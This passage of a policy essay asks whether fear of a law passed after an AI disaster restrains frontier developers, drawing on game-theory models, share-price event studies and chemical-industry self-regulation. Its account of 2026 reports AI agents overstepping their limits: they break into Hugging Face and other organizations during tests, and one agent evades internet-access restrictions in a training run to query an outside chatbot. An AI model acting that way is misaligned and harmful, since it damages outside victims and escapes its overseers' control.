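The story also suggests that *c* is very large, at least for a long delay. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that if one did so alone, his company would fall behind competitors and investors would replace him (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). His replacement would presumably release the model anyway, so the sacrifice would hardly reduce the chance of an accident, and *r* would be close to zero. According to Gilman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind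 both said in 2026 that they would stop if everyone else agreed to. An executive could still pay for better tests or tighter security, which cost much less than a pause.

Another problem is that the executive has a very large disaster in mind. Russell estimates that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money. He suggested to Gilman that an AI equivalent could be an engineered pathogen, or a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks. An executive who thinks nothing smaller would move a government has no reason to fear severe law after an accident that kills fifty people. His expectation would make ordinary failures seem politically safe, so it would not make him more careful about them.

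He may be too pessimistic about governments. The Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model three days after its release, though nobody had died. But the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, so the episode is poor evidence that governments can impose severe regulation without a disaster.

Not every executive wants to be regulated. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei's call to slow the development of AI, as Russell noted with disappointment in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. Someone with Zuckerberg's view should dislike the prospect of a strict law more than Russell's executive does. But he may also think a disaster is less likely, and if so he will give the law little thought. The threat would work best on an executive who considers a disaster fairly likely and would also hate the law that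 followed. There may be some executives like this, but people who take the danger seriously tend to want rules.

### Fear of a disaster is not fear of a law

On 5 March 2026 The Economist published the briefing *An AI disaster is getting ever closer*. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* relays the magazine's reporting that AI leaders worry their technology could soon play a part in a Chernobyl-style event. This is reported evidence, and it concerns more than one unnamed man.

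Tangermann, though, describes a worry about the disaster and the public revulsion that would follow, and doesn't mention a new law. Executives could be afraid of the deaths, the lawsuits or the loss of their customers. Tangermann also quotes Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, who compares the risk to the *Hindenburg* fire of 1937. Wooldridge says that accident destroyed the world's interest in airships. That could happen without any legislature banning them. If frontier developers are careful because they fear a collapse in demand, then that fear restrains them, rather than expected law.

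The journalists who reported this fear did not find that it had made companies cautious. In the notes to *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*, an Economist podcast episode about the magazine's coverage, the producers wrote that AI developers appeared to be putting speed before safety.

Some critics would discount everything AI executives say about catastrophe. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco executives in the 1950s responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on the science, whereas AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks. On this view, executives warn of disaster to manage regulators, so their warnings are weak evidence of what they believe.

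Russell rejects this. He told NDTV that Sam Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he could profit from saying so, and that more than 1,000 researchers at frontier companies had signed a letter about the danger. He is probably right that most of these people are sincere. But Altman's motives in 2015 can't establish what a company now worth hundreds of billions of dollars wants from its public statements. Boston 25 News describes the combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point.

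The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a researcher can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and have no opinion about what Congress would do after a smaller accident.

### What investors expected after other accidents

Economists can study expectations through share prices, without relying on what anyone says, by using a method called an event study. They estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market, then measure how far the shares depart from that pattern after a particular event. If a utility's shares normally fall half as much as the market, they should fall 0.5% when the market falls 1%. If they fall 3.5% instead, the "abnormal return" is minus 3%, a loss of $60 million for a company worth $2 billion.

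*Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) and *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) applied this method to American electric utilities. Both found that stock prices fell more for utilities that relied on nuclear power than for those that didn't. These utilities' own reactors were undamaged, so investors must have expected the accident to cost the whole industry something.

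That cost may have been regulation, but the prices alone can't prove it. Investors also learned from the accident that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought, which would have lowered the value of a nuclear utility even if the rules had stayed the same. And investors who did foresee new rules mostly expected them from the NRC, not from a post-disaster law.

Chemical companies are a closer parallel. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant belonging to Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) examined the share prices of 47 other American chemical companies and found that they fell significantly after the disaster. Companies that had written more about environmental matters in their earlier financial reports lost less. Blacconiere and Patten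 concluded that investors took these disclosures as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulation.

If that is right, a shared penalty need not fall equally on everyone, and a company can protect some of its value by preparing early. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants expected law to reward careful companies. But a company could have earned the same protection by writing a good environmental report without running a safe plant. The law that followed was also fairly mild. In 1986 Congress required companies to tell officials and local communities about hazardous chemicals, and the industry kept operating.

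These studies show that investors reacted to regulation they expected after an accident, but not that managers took care before one. The prospect of regulation may barely affect a company's share price until an accident happens. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and its investors believe that an accident anywhere in its industry would bring rules costing it $5 billion. If they put the chance of such an accident this year at one in 1,000, the expected loss is only $5 million, which a manager watching the share price would hardly notice. When an accident happens, the shares fall by about $5 billion, even though investors' beliefs about regulation haven't changed.

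No one appears to have done a comparable study of AI companies after the incidents of 2026, and one would be difficult to do. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Alphabet and Microsoft had listed shares, but they earn money from so many other businesses that a change in the outlook for AI law might not show in their share prices. The news also came out in stages over a week, so a researcher would have to decide which day's prices to measure.

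Anthropic's share price now allows a better test of whether investors expect such a law. The company's value rose above $2 trillion in its stock market offering, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarked that investors could hardly complain that Amodei hadn't warned them. That price is compatible with a modest fear of severe law. If investors saw a 2% chance of a law that would halve the company's value, they would pay 1% less for the company, a reduction of about $20 billion. Ordinary news can move the price by more than that. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's valuation in prediction markets had fallen by about 4% before the offering because its revenue had grown more slowly than people hoped.

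## Can a penalty on the whole industry restrain one company?

A penalty on the whole industry can restrain one company, but usually only a little. A company that expects severe law after a disaster has reason to spend no more on preventing one than it would save itself, even though the law would also hurt its competitors and the disaster would hurt the public far more. Companies might reduce this problem by policing one another. Economists have also found that a threat against a whole industry can work when a government ties it to conduct the government can measure. A threat triggered by an accident would work much less well.

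### What one company saves

The inequality *r* × *q* × *L* > *c* includes the company's own loss from the law, *L*, but not what everyone else would lose.

Suppose five equal developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and any disaster would bring a law costing each of them $10 billion. One developer could cut its risk to 1% by spending $200 million. That would reduce its own expected loss by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, so it declines to spend the money, although the five companies' combined expected loss would fall by $500 million.

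If the law instead cost the culprit $25 billion and the others nothing, the same precaution would save the developer $250 million, so the developer would take it. This law takes half as much money from the industry as the shared penalty but restrains the developer more.

The public has much more at stake than the industry. If a disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the precaution saves society an expected $10 billion, 20 times what it saves the five companies. Even if the companies acted together, they would turn down the precaution if it cost $600 million, though that is far less than it would save society.

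These figures slightly overstate the effect of the shared penalty, because a competitor may cause the disaster anyway. If four competitors each run a 2% risk, the chance that none of them has an accident is about 92%, so the precaution is worth about $92 million to the developer. If they each ran a 20% risk, it would be worth only $41 million. A developer that thinks its competitors are reckless therefore has less reason to be careful, because it expects the law to pass whatever it does.

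Still, a shared penalty can change a close decision. Suppose lawsuits and lost customers would cost the company responsible $15 billion even if Congress did nothing. The precaution would then be worth $150 million to the company, too little to justify taking it, but the law's $10 billion cost would raise its value to $250 million, which is enough.

A shared penalty also gives a company a reason to make its competitors safer. Suppose the $200 million pays for research that would halve the risk at all five companies if the developer published it. The yearly chance of a disaster would fall from 9.6% to 4.9%, saving the developer about $470 million, so it would pay for the research and publish it. A penalty on the culprit alone would give it no such reason to share. The incentive to share matters because, as Trout points out, companies tend to underinvest in safety research when they must pay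 for it up front and competitors can use the results. But any of the five could fund the research, so each may wait for another to do it.

### Free riders and well-meaning mistakes

Trout makes the free-rider argument about reputation. One careless AI developer could ruin the public's trust in all of them, and competition tempts each company to cut corners while its competitors suffer most of the damage. He therefore expects companies to take much less care than would be efficient. In the worst case, he thinks, the industry could collapse into an "AI winter", and consumers might lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

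Trout thinks competition encourages some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a company that fixes the problem gains sales. But a company that makes a rare catastrophe less likely has little to show its customers. As evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits the free-rider argument, but overconfidence or pressure from investors could explain it equally well.

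Even companies that cared only about the public could make a disaster more likely by acting separately. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who believes he has made superhuman AI safe, dismisses the few outsiders who have seen his work, and releases the AI.

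The chance of a mistaken release grows with the number of developers deciding separately. Suppose a type of model is dangerous, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. With one developer, the chance of a mistaken release is 10%. With five, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 41%. If the five pooled their evidence and released such a model only when a majority thought it safe, the chance would fall below 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because developers use similar tests and may share blind spots.

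Fear of a law does little to prevent this kind of mistake. The founder thinks a disaster is almost impossible, so he sees almost no chance of a penalty. If he had some doubt, a severe enough law might persuade him to check his work again, but he would benefit more from hearing why four other developers had decided to wait.

### When somebody will deploy anyway

In the five-company example, a company that takes more care makes a disaster less likely. But holding back may achieve nothing if a competitor would deploy an equally dangerous system the next day. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models this situation as a race between two players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Tan has the United States and China in mind but argues that the result holds for any race in which the winner gets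 most of the benefit and everyone suffers the catastrophe.

Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI and π the chance that the system is safe. The first player to deploy is the leader, who pays a cost *I*. If the system is safe, the follower still gets a share *S* of its value. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

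A player prefers to deploy first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both, so it cancels. What remains is the condition

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π).

*D* no longer affects the decision. Waiting does not reduce a player's risk, because the player suffers the same loss when the other player's system fails.

Suppose *I* is $10 billion, *S* is 0.1 and π is 0.8. Each player will want to deploy first once AGI is worth more than $15.6 billion, however large *D* is. The leader breaks even when AGI is worth (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π), which does rise with *D*.

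| Shared loss *D* | Value at which players want to deploy first | Value at which the leader breaks even | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.6 | 41.7 | About 26 |
| 200 | 15.6 | 69.4 | About 54 |

Tan calls this gap the "suicide region" because players inside it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. If AGI is worth 30 and *D* is 100, for instance, the leader expects to lose 8.4 and the follower 17.6, so each would rather lead. The gap widens as *D* grows. Tan's formula has the wrong sign because it subtracts the break-even value from the deployment threshold, but the conclusion is right once the subtraction is reversed.

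A penalty on the leader alone doesn't cancel out. If the leader must pay an extra 100 when its system proves unsafe, the players will wait until AGI is worth 46.9, up from the original break-even value of 41.7. Tan proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. This is stricter than the penalty in the equations, which the leader pays only if its system is unsafe. At a 20% risk, a certain forfeit of 20 would restrain the leader as much as a possible penalty of 100.

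In Tan's model, *D* is the loss from a global catastrophe. The paper does not apply the model to legislation, but the algebra works for any loss that both players share equally, so *D* can be extended to the loss from a post-disaster law. On that reading, a law that cost each developer $500 billion would restrain them no more than one that cost $5 billion. The free-rider problem leaves a company with a small incentive to be careful, but here the shared law gives it no incentive to wait, which is more damaging to the claim that expected law restrains developers.

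The result depends heavily on assuming that the other player will certainly deploy. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that it will, and that both players get nothing if neither deploys. With the same costs, shares and risks, a player would then want to deploy first only if AGI were worth more than 29.4 when *D* is 100, or 44.1 when *D* is 200. The shared loss restrains the players again because waiting might prevent the catastrophe.

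A similar difference separates Tan from Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 RAND report. According to Tan, they found that two players can stably restrain themselves when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of getting there first. Tan explains that their players choose whether to race, while the players in the newer model are already racing and assume the other will accelerate. So whether expected law restrains a developer depends partly on whether it thinks its competitors would also hold back. Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would stop if everyone else did, which suggests that they think the race could be stopped but won't drop out on their own.

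In Tan's model, a single deployment settles the race, so the total danger is the same whichever player leads. But when a company releases an ordinary new AI model, its competitors still release theirs, and each release adds some danger. The five-company example fits these decisions better, so the shared penalty gives a company a weak reason to take care.

A company that thinks it is safer than its competitors may hurry more when the shared loss is larger. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". In a winner-takes-all race, with *I* at 10 and both players' systems 80% likely to be safe, each player wants to deploy first once AGI is worth 12.5. If one player thinks its competitor's system is only 75% likely to be safe, that player's threshold drops to 6.25 when the shared loss, *D*, is 100, and to zero when *D* is 200. The player reasons that someone will run the risk anyway, so everyone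 is better off if the more careful player does. Each player may believe it is the more careful one, though at least one of them will be wrong.

### Fewer companies, unequal losses and useful laws

The free-rider problem is milder in a small industry. If a post-disaster law would cost the industry $50 billion, each of five equal companies would expect to lose $10 billion. With only two companies, each would expect to lose $25 billion, enough to make the $200 million precaution worth buying voluntarily. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the problem is milder for developers than for thousands of farmers who pollute the same river. This advantage shrinks when another company catches up.

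Companies also differ in how much a law would cost them. Suppose the same $50 billion law would cost the largest developer $30 billion and the other four $5 billion each. Halving its own risk would save the largest developer an expected $300 million, so it would buy the precaution. Each of the others would save only $50 million and would decline. The largest developer would therefore still be exposed to a disaster caused by one of the other four. In principle, it should be willing to pay for a smaller company's precaution too, if it could check that the company had taken it.

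Tan leaves unequal losses to later research, but the equations are easy to adapt. Only the difference between the players' losses affects who wants to deploy first. If the leader would lose 120 and the follower 80, the threshold rises from 15.6 to 28.1. If those losses are reversed, the threshold falls to 3.1, and the expected law encourages the race.

The law that developers expect after a disaster could make them more cautious or less, depending on what they think it would contain as well as how severe they think it would be. Congress might punish the company that caused the accident more than the rest, which would make it riskier to lead. But the law might also exempt models already on the market while requiring a licence for new ones. A developer that foresaw this would have a strong reason to release its model before a disaster happened.

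Some companies might gain from the law. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* observes that some firms may prefer regulation because it raises their rivals' costs and protects them from competition. Suppose a licensing law would cost a large developer $4 billion in audits and delays but keep out smaller competitors that would have taken $6 billion of its profits. *L* is then minus $2 billion, so this developer, like the executive Russell describes, has no reason to fear the law. It would be harder for a large developer to profit from a moratorium, so the threat of one should restrain it more than the threat of licensing.

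### Could the companies police each other?

All five companies in the example would be better off if they agreed to take the precaution. Each would spend $200 million, and the lower risk of a disaster would save it about $470 million. But a company that secretly broke the agreement would save the $200 million and add about $96 million to its own expected loss from the law. To maintain the agreement, the others would have to discover the cheating and make it cost that company more than about $104 million a year.

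Trout lists several obstacles to such an agreement among AI developers. Competitors would have to trust each other, make believable commitments, avoid breaking antitrust law, and overcome deep disagreements about how dangerous AI is. The nuclear utilities managed something similar through INPO, but only after an accident and with a regulator able to close their plants.

Trout suggests that governments could require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they would own together. Policyholders in a mutual can vote on its board, so he thinks this is the nearest practical way to let developers vote on one another's behaviour. It might help with both the free-rider problem and the unilateralist's curse, because the insurer could charge a careless company more and question an overconfident one. He doubts that collective liability for a disaster would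 be enough by itself, since the nuclear operators' shared liability after 1975 did not lead them to create such a body. His proposal would also need a new law before any disaster, so it is better seen as an alternative to relying on developers' fear of a future law.

### Threats that do produce voluntary action

Environmental economists have studied a more hopeful case, in which a government threatens an industry with a costly policy unless it reduces pollution voluntarily. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) found that a regulator and a single polluter can always reach an agreement that benefits both, and that a higher chance of legislation generally leads the company to cut pollution more. With several companies, however, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

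*Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) showed that a voluntary agreement can work despite free riding. In its simplest example, two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16. If the companies don't achieve this voluntarily, it will impose a tax of $4 a unit, and each company would then emit 8 units and earn $64 after tax. If only one company volunteers, it has to cut all 4 units itself. The table shows what each company would earn.

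| | B volunteers | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteers | A $96, B $96 | A $84, B $100 |
| A does nothing | A $100, B $84 | A $64, B $64 |

If B does nothing, A should volunteer, because it gets $84 instead of $64. If B volunteers, A should do nothing, because it gets $100 instead of $96. So exactly one company cuts its pollution and the other free rides, but the industry still meets the target. The volunteer is worse off than the free rider but better off than it would be under the tax.

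The same thing happens in larger industries. Dawson and Segerson prove that, when the companies are identical, the only stable group that meets the target is the smallest one whose members would rather volunteer than pay the tax. With five companies like those in the example and a target of 40 units instead of 50, two companies would each cut 5 units and earn $75, while the other three would each earn $100. Neither volunteer would quit, because the other could not profitably meet the target alone and the tax would follow.

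But an outcome in which nobody volunteers would also be stable. A lone volunteer among the five companies would have to eliminate all 10 units of its own pollution and would earn nothing, so each company would rather accept the tax than go first. Dawson and Segerson suggest that companies might be expected to settle on meeting the target, because none of them is worse off and some are better off. That seems optimistic if each hopes to be a free rider.

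Dawson and Segerson cite real agreements of this kind. German energy companies made voluntary agreements under the threat of a carbon tax, and Norwegian agreements followed the threat of a tax on packaging. They also quote a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of free riding by small and medium-sized companies when a trade association made the deal. These cases show that threats can get industries to negotiate, though the companies might have cut some pollution anyway.

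The threat works in this model because each volunteer knows that quitting is certain to bring the tax. No company has that much influence over whether a post-disaster law passes. In the example of the five developers, a company that skips the precaution raises the yearly chance of the law by about one percentage point, and even if all five skip it, there is a 90% chance of no disaster that year. They could skip it for several years without a disaster and conclude that they had been careful enough.

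A government could make the same $10 billion law much more effective by changing what triggers it. Suppose it threatened to impose the law unless at least three of the five developers took the $200 million precaution. Once two had agreed, a third would have to choose between spending $200 million and losing $10 billion. The other two would free ride, and all five might still wait for someone else to start, but three companies taking the precaution would be better than none. The government would have to be able to check whether developers had taken it, and the companies would have to believe the threat. The White House accord of September 2026 contains promises that an official could check, such as appointing an external auditor, but it includes no threat of a particular law if too few companies keep them.

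A negotiated scheme may also be only as strict as the most stubborn company allows. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) finds that when a regulator negotiates with several firms, the outcome depends essentially on the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control, which presumably means the one that resists hardest. If AI developers bargained as a group, the company least worried about a disaster could have the most influence over the precautions they all agreed to.

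Most of these calculations assume that companies cannot change the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* instead models an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby that both try to influence whether the legislature acts. A voluntary agreement that improves welfare still emerges, and it is more efficient than the pollution quota that the legislature might otherwise impose.

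## Do companies respond with more safety or with more lobbying?

Companies that fear a new law usually respond with both more safety and more lobbying. A frontier developer could try to prevent the accident that would lead to the law, or join its competitors in a body that polices them all. It could also hide its failures, campaign against the law, or draft a milder one and ask Congress to pass it instead. Only preventing accidents and policing one another are the kind of restraint that the expected law is supposed to produce.

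American chemical companies seem to have polluted a little less where the threat of regulation was greater, but their best-known self-regulation program did not make its members clean up faster. In 2026 AI companies paused risky work and drafted legislation, while people in the industry spent heavily on elections. Fear of a law passed after a disaster is only one possible reason for any of these actions.

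### Why lobbying can be the better buy

In the earlier example, a post-disaster law would cost each of five developers $10 billion, and one developer could save about $92 million a year by halving its own risk of a disaster. Suppose instead that a lobbying campaign could lower the chance of the law following a disaster from 100% to 90%. The yearly chance of a disaster somewhere in the industry is 9.6%, so the campaign would save each developer about $96 million a year.

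The campaign compares so well because it protects a developer from the political consequences of its competitors' accidents as well as its own. Developers may still free ride on a campaign, but they can lobby together without inspecting each other's laboratories. A successful campaign also makes safety slightly less worthwhile. Once the chance of the law has fallen to 90%, a developer that halves its own risk saves only $83 million.

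Fear of a law can also make a company secretive. A near miss that becomes public helps the people campaigning for the law, so a company has a reason to keep it quiet. If it does, its competitors lose a warning. The AI incidents of 2026 don't prove that any company hid a near miss. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, but tracing an attack takes time. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Those dates alone don't show when Anthropic first knew about the breaches.

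### Toxic chemicals and the threat of state law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal version 2000) provides some of the most direct evidence that companies clean up when they fear regulation. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money campaigning for a law.

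Suppose a strict law would be worth $100 million to consumers, but campaigning for it would cost them $30 million. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth $70 million to consumers, consumers gain nothing by campaigning, and the companies avoid the law. If campaigning cost more than $100 million, the companies could make no cuts and still avoid the law. If it cost very little, they would have to cut almost as much as the law would require, and they might prefer to risk a political fight. Voluntary cuts can therefore disappear both when a law is very unlikely and when it is almost unavoidable.

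This is a problem for the claim about AI developers. The companies in the model keep the public content enough not to organize. After an AI disaster the public would already be angry, and a good safety record would do little to calm it. A developer could avoid the law only by preventing the disaster, which partly depends on its competitors.

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues studied releases of 17 toxic chemicals in each American state from 1987 to 1992. Total releases fell by 40%, and they argue that government rules did not explain the drop because these releases were unregulated. They measured the threat of regulation by the number of members per 1,000 residents in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A state with many members already has people who want a law and know how to campaign for one.

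Environmentalists might prefer to live in clean states, so the researchers predicted membership in environmental groups from state characteristics such as education and voting, and used the predicted figure. The average state had 2.2 members per 1,000 residents. One more member per 1,000 was associated with about 5% less pollution for each dollar of goods that the main polluting industries shipped. The effect was statistically significant but modest, since pollution per dollar was falling by about 9% a year anyway.

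It is also hard to be sure that the threat of law caused companies to cut their emissions. Environmentalists are customers, employees and neighbours as well as voters, so they can embarrass a company without a new law. In 1989 the federal government began publishing companies' toxic releases. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study in which the reporting companies lost $4.1 million in stock value on the day the figures came out, and another in which the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their peers did. Investors may have feared regulation, but they may also have feared lawsuits or seen the waste as a sign of bad management.

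The companies in the study also faced a different kind of threat. They could make state regulation less likely by reducing pollution that anyone could look up. When an AI developer makes a rare accident less likely, the improvement is much harder for the public to see or reward.

One result from the model makes it harder to treat safety and lobbying as alternatives. If a campaign for a law begins after a company has already cut its pollution, the company lobbies harder against the law because further cuts are more expensive. Consumers lobby less because they have less left to gain. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that already runs costly safety tests might resist a law requiring more of them especially hard, and its spending on safety would not show that it had accepted regulation.

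### A code without penalties

The chemical industry's main attempt to police itself followed the Bhopal disaster of 1984. The public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The trade magazine Chemical Processing mentions that some people believe the programme began as a defensive action to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

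Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same industry. Companies were more likely to join if they were larger, better known, or more polluting than similar businesses.

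Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly. King and Lenox found no significant effect either way when they used a stricter method that allowed for lasting differences between companies. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have helped most by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

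They think that a code without penalties can work as a "smoke screen". A careless company joins, looks much like the careful ones, and can point to its membership after an accident. Barnett and King later found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical company's accident hurt other companies more after a major crisis in the industry and less after the industry created its self-regulatory body. The programme may therefore have made accidents less damaging to the industry's reputation without making its members pollute less. An AI industry body that did the same would weaken the threat that is supposed to keep developers careful.

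The programme looks much better when judged by accidents than by routine pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because careful companies might be more likely to join, the researchers used differences in pressure from pollution regulators, which affected whether a company joined but should not have affected accidents at its plants. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

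Both estimates favour the programme, and the claim about AI concerns accidents. A chemical company also loses a good deal when its own plant explodes, so it has a reason to follow good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody can punish it for ignoring it. AI developers may have a similar reason to use one another's methods for containing their agents.

King and Lenox recommended that informed outsiders impose penalties. The industry replied that it had already replaced the programme's old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Wider outside certification became mandatory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found that it had no significant effect at 1,136 plants. Auditors may not change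 much if they can only report problems. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. INPO had that combination, with a regulator that could close a plant.

### The pauses of summer 2026

AI companies held back some work after the incidents of 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had taken a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

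In September OpenAI also stopped a training run after an agent in the run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The company suspended other work in which its most capable models could use tools. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

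The shelved release is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales and lost time to competitors. The timing also fits the claim, since the companies acted after limited failures and before a disaster. But on 3 September, between the pauses, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated at the highest level of its own cyber-risk scale, though it restricted the model's most dangerous abilities.

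Several other motives would explain the pauses equally well. Businesses don't want to buy agents that ignore their instructions. Victims of a break-in can sue. Some employees were alarmed enough to resign, and Anthropic was about to offer shares to the public. The people in charge may also have been frightened by what their models had done, whatever they expected Congress to do.

In the summer of 2026, the companies saw their own agents attack outsiders, and Congress started to discuss bills in response. These changes are a more natural explanation than fear of a post-disaster law, which was not new. Anthropic had warned of "knee-jerk regulation" in 2024, but fear of such a law had not made either company contain its tests properly.

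A defender of the claim can answer that the incidents strengthened the old fear by showing that a disaster was more likely than the companies had thought. Suppose the developer facing a possible law that would cost it $50 billion had believed that a pause would lower the chance of an accident by 0.01 percentage points, and now believes the reduction would be 0.1 points. If it still thinks an accident would have a 50% chance of leading to the law, the value of the pause rises from $2.5 million to $25 million. This answer is reasonable, but the same change in belief would also make a pause more attractive to a company that feared lawsuits or cared about the victims.

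### An industry forum and a dropped pledge

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, days after making voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The forum lets them share safety research and agree on good practice. Unlike INPO, it does not inspect and grade its members.

No AI disaster had happened by that date, which suggests that the companies were responding to government interest. They may also have wanted to learn from each other, reassure customers, or influence future standards. The forum has far fewer members than the chemical association, which should make free riding easier to notice. But its members compete more fiercely than nuclear utilities did, and it isn't backed by a regulator that can shut them down. The chemical evidence suggests that the forum might help willing companies prevent accidents but do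 little about an unwilling one.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle increasingly dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

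Anthropic's conduct is a serious problem for the claim that expected law restrains developers. It has written more clearly than any other developer about the law that might follow a disaster, yet it still weakened its main promise of restraint. Pressure from competitors seems to have mattered more. A kinder reading is that Anthropic still intended to be careful and thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone worse. It did pause some of its work that summer under the weaker policy, so a weaker promise need not mean weaker conduct in every case. But those pauses covered particular activities for a few weeks, whereas the old pledge concerned the development of its models as a whole.

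### Money in the midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) writes that the industry's committees aim to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promote them. The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million in the second half of that year, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million between them, and the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Stan calls the committees "backed by OpenAI", but Brockman's donations were personal.

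The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had written a major state AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him. A committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost the primary 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays figures from CNBC.

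The same figures show that AI money went to both sides. By 20 October, Leading the Future's network had spent about $34 million on federal races, while groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million. Anthropic's support for those groups is hard to describe as an attempt to escape regulation. It may sincerely want stricter rules, or prefer a reasonable law now to a worse one later. It may also expect that rules matching its existing practices would cost its competitors more than they cost Anthropic.

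Leading the Future started almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in and targeted laws that states were already considering. Its spending is good evidence that people in the industry will pay to fight a law they can foresee, but much weaker evidence that they would pay to fight one that might follow a disaster.

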